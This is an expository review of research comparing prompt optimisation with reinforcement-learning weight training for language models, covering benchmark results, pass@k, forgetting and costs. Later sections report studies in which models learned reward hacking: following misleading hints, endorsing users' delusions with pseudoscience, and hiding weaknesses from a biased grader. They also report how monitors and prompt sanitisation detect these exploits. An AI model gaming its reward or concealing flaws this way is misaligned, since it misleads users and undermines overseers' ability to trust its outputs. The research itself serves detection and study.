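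On questions that required a search tool, GRPO clearly beat prompt optimisation alone, scoring 44.2% against 34.0% with gpt-oss-120b, while E-SPL reached 48.6%. A shortage of training data in mathematics doesn't explain why GRPO did so much better on search, because the search task had only 196 training problems and the AIME run had 100. The two runs also used different models, and the search test had only 64 questions.

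The learned mathematics prompts contained general strategies, such as testing small cases, and advice on when to use particular theorems. Some of the advice was wrong in special cases but still useful. DeepSeek-V3.1 could apply the advice, but the fine-tuned Qwen model in the Polaris experiment gained almost nothing from its prompts. How well prompts work on mathematics seems to depend heavily on the model.

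### Does it help to optimise the prompt first?

The simplest way to combine the methods is to find a good prompt and then train the weights with it. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tested an early version of this called BetterTogether, which alternated between choosing worked examples for the prompt and fine-tuning the model on its own successful rollouts. Some combination of the two was best in 7 of 9 model-task pairs.

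Optimising only the prompts beat training only the weights in all eight pairings where both were possible. In the ninth, Llama 2 produced too few correct answers to fine-tune on. However, the weight training was a weak form, because the model only imitated answers it could already produce. The prompt optimiser also used no textual feedback.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, replaced the fine-tuning with mmGRPO, a version of GRPO for systems that make several model calls. mmGRPO compares the outputs of the same module across rollouts and gives each output the final score of its rollout. To optimise prompts they used MIPROv2, which learns from scores. The tasks were sorting bank customers' questions, protecting personal information, and finding evidence for HoVer claims. Averaged over these tasks and two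 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy was 66.3% before optimisation, 70.0% with optimised prompts, 71.2% with mmGRPO, and 73.4% with prompt optimisation followed by mmGRPO.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* found no such benefit. Running GEPA once and then reinforcement learning gave 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, almost exactly the same as reinforcement learning alone. The results may differ because the mmGRPO runs were shorter, with 36,000 rollouts, about an eighth as many as the CodeIO run. A good prompt may give an early advantage that disappears once reinforcement learning has had time to learn the same thing.

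The mmGRPO baseline could also have been stronger. Ziems and colleagues later treated each rollout as a whole, switched to the CISPO algorithm and adjusted some settings. On HoVer with Qwen3-8B, these changes raised the score for reinforcement learning alone from 71.0% to 75.3%, above the 71.5% they had reached by combining mmGRPO with prompt optimisation.

Continuing to revise the prompt during training seems to work better than revising it once beforehand. On AIME 2025, E-SPL scored 60.6%, compared with 58.1% for one round of prompt evolution followed by GRPO. The difference is less than one problem, but it agrees with the larger experiments on CodeIO and HoVer-hard. A prompt produced with GEPA for the untrained model addresses that model's mistakes, and a partly trained model makes different ones.

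### Using text to guide exploration

Text can also help reinforcement learning without becoming a permanent prompt. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *LANPO* (2025), the model sometimes reads lessons from earlier attempts during training, which is meant to help it produce better attempts to learn from, but only the score determines how its weights change.

Li and colleagues first tried showing the model the correct answer to the problem it was working on. Its training accuracy rose quickly but its test accuracy didn't, because it had learned to use the leaked answer. They also tried showing it solutions to other problems, which it often didn't use. LANPO therefore has the model either criticise its own earlier attempts, without being told whether they were right, or read general principles drawn from similar problems.

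With Qwen3-14B, the version based on self-criticism averaged 64.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for GRPO. Letting it also revise its answers during the test raised its average to 67.8%, but this gave it extra attempts.

LANPO did less well in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, where it scored 37.9% on CodeIO and 18.0% on HoVer-hard, both below reinforcement learning alone. The original method first fine-tunes the model to write and use lessons, a stage that the description of the replication doesn't mention. LANPO's benefit may also be specific to mathematics.

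### What the extra reward costs

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on three tasks whose reward functions have deliberate flaws. In one, half the questions include a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model is rewarded for following it. In another, the reward is higher when the model agrees with the delusions of users who trust AI. In the third, the model builds chains of words for a grader, which it can mislead by not admitting weaknesses. Although the rewarded behaviour is undesirable, the rewards still measure how well each method optimises a given reward function.

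GEPA had a budget of 1,000 calls to the model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, while reinforcement learning had between about 20,000 and 160,000, or roughly 20 to 160 times as many. These ratios compare full budgets rather than the calls needed to reach the same reward, so reinforcement learning might have passed GEPA well before its budget ran out. On two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning.

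Some of the shortfall arose because GEPA's search missed prompts that would have made the frozen model perform better. On the word chains, Biddulph and Carroll showed responses from the model already trained with reinforcement learning to the reflection model, which raised the average reward by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In another case, prompt optimisation found the right strategy, but the model didn't reliably give the system prompt priority over the user's message. One type of hint was the model's own earlier answer, and the optimised prompt correctly told it to repeat that answer. However, the user's message told it not to anchor on its previous response. The average reward rose from 0.69 to 0.87 when Biddulph and Carroll removed the conflicting sentence.

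Ziems and colleagues also found that mmGRPO took much more GPU time than MIPROv2. MIPROv2 took an average of 1.4 hours on one H100 GPU, and mmGRPO took 18.7 hours on two. mmGRPO therefore used 27 times as much GPU time, and its accuracy was 1.2 points higher.

GEPA and reinforcement learning can be used together. In Fast-Slow Training, adding GEPA increased the number of rollouts per step by 18% to 48%, but the combined method matched reinforcement learning's best score with 16% to 51% fewer rollouts in total because it needed fewer steps. On CodeIO, each step took twice as long, but Fast-Slow Training needed only a third as many steps.

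### Which tasks favour prompts, and which favour weights?

Prompt optimisation works best when a few sentences can give the model what it lacks and the model can act on them. The star-graph puzzle is the clearest example. HoVer-hard is partly like this. The model can immediately follow the advice in the optimised prompt, which is to search for exact Wikipedia titles and to include the article that links two others, but choosing the right titles for a new claim still takes skill.

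Training the weights works better than optimising the prompt when the model can use the right method but does so unreliably. The optimised CodeIO prompt repeatedly instructs the model to trace every step of the program and never to invent a number. These instructions can stop it from guessing, but they can't prevent errors partway through a long calculation. Reinforcement learning can reward the traces that end correctly over many thousands of attempts, which is probably why it gained more than twice as much as prompt optimisation.

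Zhang and colleagues describe this as a difference between declarative knowledge, which a model can put into words, and procedural knowledge, which it can't fully express. They call this an intuition, not a mechanism they measured. They also find it hard to predict which kind will matter more on a new task, since one task may need both.

The choice between prompt optimisation and weight training can depend as much on the available resources as on the task. With only a few thousand rollouts, or a model whose weights are unavailable, prompt optimisation is often the better choice even if weight training would eventually perform better. It is also a low-compute way to find out what is limiting a model. If the prompt already contains the right instructions and the traces show the model failing to follow them, the weights are more likely to need changing than the prompt.

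## Can training the weights take a model past what it could already do?

Training the weights isn't bound by the context ceiling, because it can change what the model does with any text it reads. But reinforcement learning may have its own limit, since it learns from answers the model itself produces.

### How pass@k can fall while accuracy rises

Researchers look for this limit with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

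pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the average over a test is close to the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 90%, but the model almost abandons the approach that worked on the second, which drops to 0.01%. The averages are:

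| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0% | 57.7% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45.0% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the original is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and has a checker to pick out the correct one.

Training that makes a model's existing solutions more likely is called *sharpening*. Training might also teach a model to combine its existing skills into solutions it would almost never have found, or add a fact or method it lacked.

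Sharpening and recombination are hard to tell apart. Suppose a proof takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It then completes the proof once in 100,000 attempts on average, and pass@256 is 0.3%. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 60%, it completes the proof 7.8% of the time and pass@256 is almost 100%. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, but the model can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved in 256 attempts before.

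### Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

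On AIME24, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test covered only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On held-out problems, each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so none of the algorithms came close to producing a model that reliably solved every problem the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

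A base model given hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems. On AIME24, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. They also checked whether the trained model fell behind only because its answers had become less varied. Raising its sampling temperature, which makes the answers more random, helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

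Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. The teacher's text contained methods the student might never have produced, so this is the experiment most likely to have given a model new knowledge. But the student may also have learned from the demonstrations how to combine skills it already had.

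The results apply to particular training recipes and don't prove a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Most of the mathematics models trained on GSM8K and MATH, which contain many problems the base models could already solve, so there was little need to discover anything new. Raising the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model.

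### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The best-known reply, NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), describes a much longer training run on a more varied set of tasks. The trained model had higher pass@k than its base model at both small and large k, and it solved some tasks that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. Both findings can be right, since a model has a much better chance of learning something new from a long run on unfamiliar puzzles than from a short run on familiar mathematics.

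More recent work asks what ordinary reinforcement learning needs to take a model beyond the base model's range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within that range. It argues that problems at the edge of the range give no reward to learn from, so training on them needs some external structure first. It tests for real expansion by checking whether previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

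That test is hard to apply because chance alone can make a problem look newly solved. *Flat-RLVR* (October 2026) samples each problem 256 times before and after training and counts it as solvable if any attempt succeeds. Problems then fall into four groups: solvable by both models, by neither, only before training ("forgotten") or only after it ("newly solved"). A model with a 0.27% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Even if training changed nothing, about a quarter of such problems would look newly solved and another quarter forgotten. A few newly solved problems are therefore weak evidence of expansion unless they clearly outnumber the forgotten ones or the trained model solves them often.

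### Learning before the first success

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and such groups are common on difficult data. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics training set, and it failed all 32 on more than half of the problems.

Suppose a model solves a question once in 2,000 attempts, and a trainer runs 16 attempts per step on that question alone. The first success comes after about 125 steps on average. Until then the weights don't change, so the training run is only sampling repeatedly from the base model.

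Qu and colleagues tried standard ways of encouraging exploration, rewarding the model for less predictable text and allowing larger updates from rare successes. Both made its output more random but didn't noticeably increase the number of hard problems it could solve. Training directly for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, did worse than ordinary training. If all attempts fail, pass@k is zero too, so it gives no more guidance than the original score.

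A model can start learning from textual feedback before any of its attempts succeed, as happened on the star-graph puzzle. Hübotter and colleagues tested whether SDPO could do the same by training Qwen3-8B on one LiveCodeBench question at a time. The model made 16 attempts, SDPO updated its weights using feedback such as error messages, and the model tried again.

The experiment compared SDPO with repeated sampling from the unchanged model and with *multi-turn prompting*, which puts the feedback from earlier attempts into the frozen model's prompt. Multi-turn prompting and SDPO receive the same kind of feedback, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between storing feedback in the prompt and storing it in the weights.

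On nine "very hard" questions, the base model's pass@64 was below 0.03, which corresponds to less than about one success in 2,000 attempts. The results were:

| | SDPO | Multi-turn prompting | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution within 2,750 attempts | 53.2% | 35.6% | 41.5% |
| Mean attempts needed, counting a failed run as 2,750 | 1,739 | 2,121 | 2,180 |
| Questions solved at least once | 9 | 8 | 4 |

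Hübotter and colleagues say that SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other methods, which is true at the point where each method had a 22% chance of having found a solution. Averaged over whole runs, it needed only about a fifth fewer attempts. On a larger set of 19 hard questions that includes these nine, SDPO found a solution 78% of the time, compared with 72.3% for repeated sampling and 68.4% for multi-turn prompting. It needed twice as many attempts as repeated sampling on one of the 19 questions and less than a thirteenth as many on another.

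The last row of the table makes SDPO's advantage look larger than it is. Hübotter and colleagues kept only questions that at least one method had solved, so SDPO's nine out of nine doesn't mean it can solve every question of this difficulty. SDPO and multi-turn prompting also had five runs per question, while repeated sampling had a single pool of 2,944 attempts.

That pool makes the repeated-sampling result very uncertain. Repeated sampling averaged 1,466 attempts on each of the four questions it solved, which is the mean that exactly one success in 2,944 attempts would give. Those four successes account for the whole 41.5%, so a second pool could easily have produced a much higher or lower figure. The comparison with multi-turn prompting is more reliable, since SDPO succeeded in about 24 of 45 runs and multi-turn prompting in about 16.

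Only SDPO solved question 3. Its earliest success came after 321 attempts, or 20 weight updates, and its average implies that at least two of the five runs succeeded. The base model failed all 2,944 of its attempts but may still have been able to solve the question, since a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 would fail that many times in a row about 5% of the time. Still, the feedback led the model to a solution that it would rarely, if ever, have found by sampling. The feedback described failures and didn't include a working program, so the model seems more likely to have recombined programming skills it already had than to have learned a new technique.

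When the untrained model read feedback on a single failed attempt and tried again, it never succeeded on 15 of the 19 questions. Multi-turn prompting could use many rounds of feedback, but on the very hard questions it filled its context after about 1,000 attempts and then had to discard the oldest feedback. This may partly explain why it fell behind SDPO, which can keep accumulating changes in the weights.

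### Starting from part of a solution

A developer who has a correct solution can use it to help the model reach its first success. Training the model to imitate the solution is the direct approach, but Qu and colleagues found that it damaged the model's own reasoning. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), shows the model only the beginning of the solution:

1. For each hard problem, find the shortest opening section of a human-written solution from which the base model can reach the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
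2. Make a second copy of the problem that includes this opening and an instruction to continue from it.
3. Run reinforcement learning on equal numbers of the original problems and the copies. The trainer rewards only text that the model writes itself.

The hard set contained 256 problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts. HMMT 2025 is a mathematics competition that the training didn't include. No prompt in these evaluations contained part of a solution:

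| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| The same, with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
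| The same, with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning could reach 13.6% on problems that were supposed to give it no reward because the untrained model already solved them 0.6% of the time when tested again. A problem with a 0.5% success rate will show no successes in 128 attempts about half the time, so many of these problems were very hard for the model but not impossible. At that rate, about 4% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, or roughly ten problems in each pass through the set, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start slowly.

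POPE's advantage was small when the model trained only on hard problems and much larger when the training data also included easy ones. Without POPE, the model trained on the mixture improved on the easy problems but made little progress on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which updates from problems on which the model already earns reward hinder learning on the others. The mixed setting is probably the more realistic test, since developers usually train on a mixture.

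The model was trained on the same hard-set problems it was tested on, so HMMT is better evidence of a general improvement. On HMMT, POPE raised pass@16 by about 10 points compared with training on the same mixture without it. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the disagreement with Yue and colleagues, who found that base models often trailed the trained models at 16 attempts and overtook them with more attempts.

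Qu and colleagues think POPE works because the model often goes back over the opening and reconsiders it, and so practises ideas close to those it might produce without help. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It then did better on problems that included the opening and worse on those that didn't. POPE may also work for a simpler reason. When a model restates part of the human solution in its own words, those words become part of an answer that training can reward, so some of the solution's ideas can enter the weights even though the trainer never uses the solution as a target.

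The results fit recombination best, because the model could finish these solutions but rarely found the right beginning. Qu and colleagues say that when a problem requires knowledge the model doesn't have, a partial solution may not be enough, and developers may need to train the model directly on the solution's content.

A partial solution also differs from an error message because it gives the model a correct start instead of describing its mistake. Someone must already have solved the problem to provide one.

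### Searching with a frozen model or training it on one problem

When the aim is to beat the best known result on an open problem, there is no solution to copy. One approach, made famous by Google's AlphaEvolve, keeps the model's weights fixed. The system stores the programs it has tried along with their scores, shows the model a promising one and asks for an improvement. By building on earlier programs in many small steps, the model can reach a result that it would never have written in one attempt.

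Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, ran this kind of search with and without training the model on the results. The training used GRPO and numerical scores, with no written critiques. The tasks included packing 26 circles into a square with the largest total radius, finding a matrix with a large determinant (the Hadamard task), and tightening the constants in two mathematical inequalities. Each step produced 512 new programs, and the table gives averages over three runs:

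| Task and model size | Trained | Frozen, same number of steps | Frozen, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, 1.5B (higher is better) | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| Hadamard, 1.5B (higher) | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |
| Third inequality, 1.5B (lower) | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Circle packing, 8B (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.63542 | 2.63595 |
| Hadamard, 8B (higher) | 0.570 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
| Third inequality, 8B (lower) | 1.521 | 1.550 | 1.549 |
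| Second inequality, 8B (higher) | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.942 |

Training helped in every row at equal steps. In the last column, the frozen search had three times as many steps for the smaller model and about one and a half times as many for the larger one, but it overtook training only on the Hadamard task with the smaller model. Circle packing with the larger model left almost no room to improve, and the frozen version had already beaten AlphaEvolve's result.

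Wang and colleagues froze the smaller model after its circle-packing training and used it to search on other tasks. On average it did better than the original model, so it had learned something more general about improving programs. When the smaller model was rewarded only for valid formatting, it did slightly worse than the frozen model on the third inequality.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a training method designed to find one excellent solution. It trains gpt-oss-120b on a single problem for 50 steps of 512 attempts, which costs about $500. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. Attempts can start from an earlier solution, and the method prefers solutions that have high scores and that the search has explored less. The training objective also favours the best attempts over a good average, by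 weighting each attempt with score R in proportion to e^(βR). The larger β is, the more the best attempts dominate the update.

An ablation separates these parts. The task was to write a fast GPU kernel for an operation used in predicting protein structures, and every version had the same number of attempts:

| | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling from the frozen model | 5,352 |
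| Training for the average score, starting from scratch each time | 5,329 |
| Training for the best score, starting from scratch each time | 5,274 |
| Frozen model, reusing earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Training for the average score, reusing earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover: training for the best score, reusing earlier solutions | 1,203 |
| Best human entry | 1,371 |

Most of the improvement came from putting earlier solutions in the prompt, which needs no training. Training without this reuse achieved almost nothing. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning that always restarted from the original program did worse than their search with frozen weights. With reuse, training for the average score saved only another 4%, while training for the best score saved 42% and beat the human record. These appear to be single runs, so the 4% could be noise, but the larger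 differences are unlikely to be.

With the same model and number of attempts, TTT-Discover beat repeated sampling on every problem where its developers ran both. The size of the advantage varied a lot. On a problem of Erdős's, where a lower bound is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 and repeated sampling reached 0.380906. Both improved on AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, so repeated sampling from the frozen model was enough to set a record. On a biology task, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that used the same frozen model, scored 0.70. OpenEvolve might have scored higher if its long prompts had left the model enough room to finish more of its answers.

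The kernel result looks more like recombination than new knowledge. The competition's organisers wrote that the winning strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. The model combined several operations into one, used less precise numbers and left the largest multiplication to an existing library. But the model also learned from the running times how each program performed on real hardware, which it couldn't have known from its original training. Reinforcement learning can therefore add small amounts of knowledge, as long as the model can produce programs worth measuring.

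TTT-Discover makes progress without textual feedback because its scores are continuous. A kernel that takes 5,000 microseconds scores better than one that takes 5,300, so the model can learn from differences between attempts long before it sets a record. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say the method can't yet handle problems with only pass-or-fail rewards. On such problems, SDPO relies on error messages.

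Training the model that writes the solutions may not be necessary either. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and freezes the much larger model that writes the programs. The small model stores lessons from the search in its weights and passes them to the larger model as text.

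## What is gained and lost when a lesson goes into the weights and not the prompt?

Training the weights can take a model further than a prompt can, but it has side effects that a score on the trained task doesn't show. A prompt affects only the calls that include it, and deleting it restores the model's original behaviour exactly. A weight update changes the parameters that the model uses for every task, including tasks the developer never tests. It is also harder to inspect than a prompt, because nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading eight billion numbers.

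### What the model loses on other tasks

Hübotter and colleagues checked for forgetting by testing Qwen3-8B on three unrelated benchmarks before and after training it on programming. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact formatting instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. ArenaHard has separate sections for hard requests and creative writing, and a language model judges the answers.

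| | Programming (trained) | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard | ArenaHard, creative | MMLU-Pro | Average without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |
| Imitating the self-teacher's correct answers | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |

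GRPO lowered the average score outside programming by 1.7 points and SDPO by 1.1, so neither caused much forgetting. The losses were mostly on open-ended requests. Creative writing scores fell by about a fifth with both methods, while MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed. SDPO improved programming more than GRPO did, but the 0.6-point difference between their average losses is too small to mean much. Training the model to imitate the self-teacher's answers caused the largest losses, including about a third of the creative writing score.

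### Drift from the base model

Another way to look for side effects is to use the KL divergence to measure how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the base model's. A large shift often accompanies forgetting, though a shift isn't harmful in itself.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* reports that Fast-Slow Training, which optimises the prompt as well as the weights, reached the same reward as reinforcement learning alone with up to 70% less drift in the weights. The reduction was 78% for Qwen3-32B on HoVer-hard. On medical questions, where a language model graded the answers against a list of criteria, Qwen3-4B drifted about a third as far with Fast-Slow Training as with reinforcement learning alone and earned a higher reward.

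The weights probably drifted less partly because they learned less. In the medical experiment, the model used its optimised prompt when its reward was measured, but not when its drift was measured. On CodeIO, the weights from Fast-Slow Training did much worse without their prompt than those from reinforcement learning alone. The smaller drift benefits a developer who keeps the prompt, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone moved the weights further than necessary.

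On mathematics, where the prompts barely helped the model, both methods made it drift equally far for a given reward. Less drift didn't clearly help on unfamiliar tasks either. When the researchers removed the optimised prompts and tested both kinds of model on benchmarks outside the training data, the scores were about the same.

### Learning a second task

A model's *plasticity* is its ability to learn new tasks after earlier training. *Learning, Fast and Slow* tests plasticity by training a model on mathematics or physics with one of the two methods, then training it on HoVer-hard for 400 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. The second stage is the same for every model and uses no optimised prompt, so any difference in how well the models learn comes from their weights.

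When the model was trained on HoVer-hard after reinforcement learning on mathematics, its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. After Fast-Slow Training on mathematics, it learned HoVer-hard almost as well as a model with no earlier training. The gap between the two methods was much smaller after training on physics, with the models reaching 19.9% and 24.2%.

Drift doesn't readily explain the collapse, because mathematics was the task on which both methods drifted equally far. HoVer-hard itself may be part of the cause. An untrained model rarely solves its problems, so if earlier training makes successes slightly rarer, reinforcement learning may have almost none to learn from. The results also seem to come from single runs, so luck could have played a part.

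Another experiment trained one model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. Reinforcement learning stalled on CodeIO, and the researchers tried several remedies:

| Method | CodeIO accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 20.4 |
| With problems from earlier tasks mixed in | 19.1 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the base model | 20.2 |
| With a prompt optimised once at the start of each task | 34.2 |
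| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6 |

Forgetting can't explain these differences, since every method kept 44% to 46% accuracy on HoVer. Penalising drift didn't help, although the penalty was small. One prompt search per task produced about two thirds of Fast-Slow Training's advantage, so much of the benefit came from having a prompt that suited the new task, and the weights may not have been much better at learning.

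With the tasks in the opposite order, Fast-Slow Training again had the higher average, 53.1% against 48.8%, but reinforcement learning alone did better on HoVer, the last task.

### Can a developer read what the optimiser learned?

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether exploits of a flawed reward are easier to detect in an optimised prompt or in the reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning. They used the three environments described earlier, which reward a model for following misleading hints, endorsing delusions and hiding a word chain's weaknesses.

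Their monitor was a language model that read either the prompt or the reasoning. Its *recall* is the share of exploits for which that text states the strategy. Two people also labelled samples of 15 prompts and 15 pieces of reasoning from each environment, all from cases in which the model had exploited the flaw. The table shows how many of the 15 each person judged to state the strategy:

| | Optimised prompts | Reasoning after reinforcement learning |
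|---|---|---|
| Hints | 15 and 15 | 12 and 11 |
| Delusions | 11 and 11 | 1 and 4 |
| Word chains | 8 and 7 | 0 and 0 |

About half of each sample came from models that used the exploit less than 60% of the time. Among models that used it more than 60% of the time on word chains, the monitor's recall from the reasoning was 1%. Its recall from the prompts was 93% when the optimiser was told to look for exploits and 32% otherwise. On delusions, recall from the reasoning of the models that exploited the flaw most was 45%, although Biddulph and Carroll estimate that it would have been about 75% with a different judge. The hints were easy to detect from either the prompts or the reasoning. The monitor flagged 603 of the 632 prompts, and the model often mentioned the hint in its reasoning even before training.

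The flags were usually accurate, since 78% to 87% of flagged prompts, depending on the environment, made the model exploit the flaw at least 40% of the time.

A prompt can usually change a frozen model's behaviour only by describing what to do, whereas reinforcement learning can make a behaviour more likely without the model describing it. A developer can read a prompt once before release, but the model's reasoning is different for every answer.

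However, these environments favour prompts because the model can carry out the exploits without reasoning. A complicated exploit, such as getting around a set of programming tests, usually takes planning that shows up in the reasoning. For such exploits, Biddulph and Carroll expect optimised prompts to be about as readable as the reasoning.

Three of their four versions of GEPA also asked the optimiser to look for exploits. Ordinary GEPA rarely found exploits on delusions or word chains, and the 32% figure comes from a single run. Asking for exploits is reasonable for a developer who wants to find flaws in a reward, but a developer who only wants to optimise a prompt may get a less explicit prompt.

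A prompt also doesn't need to ask for behaviour the model already shows. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own answers, so the optimiser didn't need to add an instruction against it.

### Deleting the exploit

A developer who finds an unwanted instruction in a prompt can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll automated this step, which they call *sanitisation*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each optimised prompt and a description of the exploit, and asked it to remove anything likely to cause that behaviour.

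Exploitation then fell in all three environments, and the *true reward*, which measures what the developer wants, rose. On word chains, exploitation fell from 47.0% to 24.7%, and the true reward rose from 0.392 to 0.492. But half of the true reward on this task is a score for honest self-criticism, so the 22-point fall in exploitation would by itself add about 0.11. That is enough to explain the whole increase, so the word chains themselves probably didn't get better.

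Sanitisation worked less well on word chains when Gemini received only a general definition of exploiting a reward, and the exploitation rate was 43.4%. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which seem harmless unless one knows that the user has asked for a critique. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Some prompts encouraged an exploit without stating it. One described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another told the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. A careful reader would probably notice that these instructions were odd.

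Weights can't be edited this way. The usual remedy is to correct the reward and train again, which is difficult when the reward comes from human preferences that the developer can't change.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

In the word-chain task, a biased grader may mark an answer down for admitting weaknesses, so both GEPA and reinforcement learning can teach the model to hide them.

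Testing each new prompt doesn't prevent the problem, because the test uses the same biased score. With the misleading hints, the best prompts for the six types of hint earned between 0.86 and 0.90 on the flawed reward but 0.38 to 0.40 on the true reward. Testing can reject a critique that is wrong about how to raise the score, but it can't detect that the score measures the wrong thing.

Simple factual errors in feedback may matter less in prompt optimisation, since false answers did not significantly reduce performance in the experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

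SDPO is more exposed to bad feedback because it doesn't test an update before keeping it. The closest evidence comes from a version in which Hübotter and colleagues also showed the self-teacher the student's original attempt. This lowered the student's final accuracy. The student also explored a narrower range of answers, and the average entropy of its token probabilities was 0.23, compared with 0.38 when the self-teacher didn't see the attempt.

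That experiment biased the self-teacher but did not make the feedback false. A direct comparison would involve giving the same false critiques to a prompt optimiser and a weight trainer and measuring the damage to each.

### The cost of every call

During Fast-Slow Training, the CodeIO prompt grew from about 50 words to more than 600, mostly through warnings about particular mistakes. The longer prompt adds roughly 750 tokens to every call. Many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of every call, but it still costs something.

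Much of a learned prompt may be unnecessary. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide prompts into segments and propose sets of them to delete, then tested the shorter versions. In all three environments, they could cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward. Further cuts lowered the reward slightly more. One prompt went from 742 characters to 208, and its reward fell from 0.90 to 0.87. Shorter prompts are also easier to check, because a larger share of their instructions affects the result.

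Weight training takes more compute at the start but needs no extra prompt text afterwards, and it can also shorten the answers. On chemistry questions, Olmo3-7B gave answers up to eleven times shorter after SDPO than after GRPO, with higher accuracy. Shorter answers can save more time than a shorter prompt would, since a model writes text more slowly than it reads. However, each trained version is another set of weights to store and run, while one frozen model can do many tasks with different prompts. LoRA narrows this difference because only the small added matrices change from task to task.

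### Moving a prompt into the weights

A developer could try to get the benefits of both by optimising a prompt, reading and editing it, and then transferring its content to the weights. Self-distillation is one way to do this, though on HoVer-hard it levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, describe a method that doesn't use ordinary training. It builds on a proof that a small change to the weights of a transformer block can exactly reproduce an instruction's effect on a given token. The required change is different for each token, and computing it means running the model with the instruction present. The method therefore looks for a single change that works reasonably well for all tokens:

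1. Run the model on a few examples with the instruction in the prompt, and record the output of the attention step in each layer.
2. Run it again without the instruction, and subtract the new outputs from the old ones.
3. In each layer, average these differences to get a vector, and use least squares to fit a matrix that reproduces them as closely as possible.
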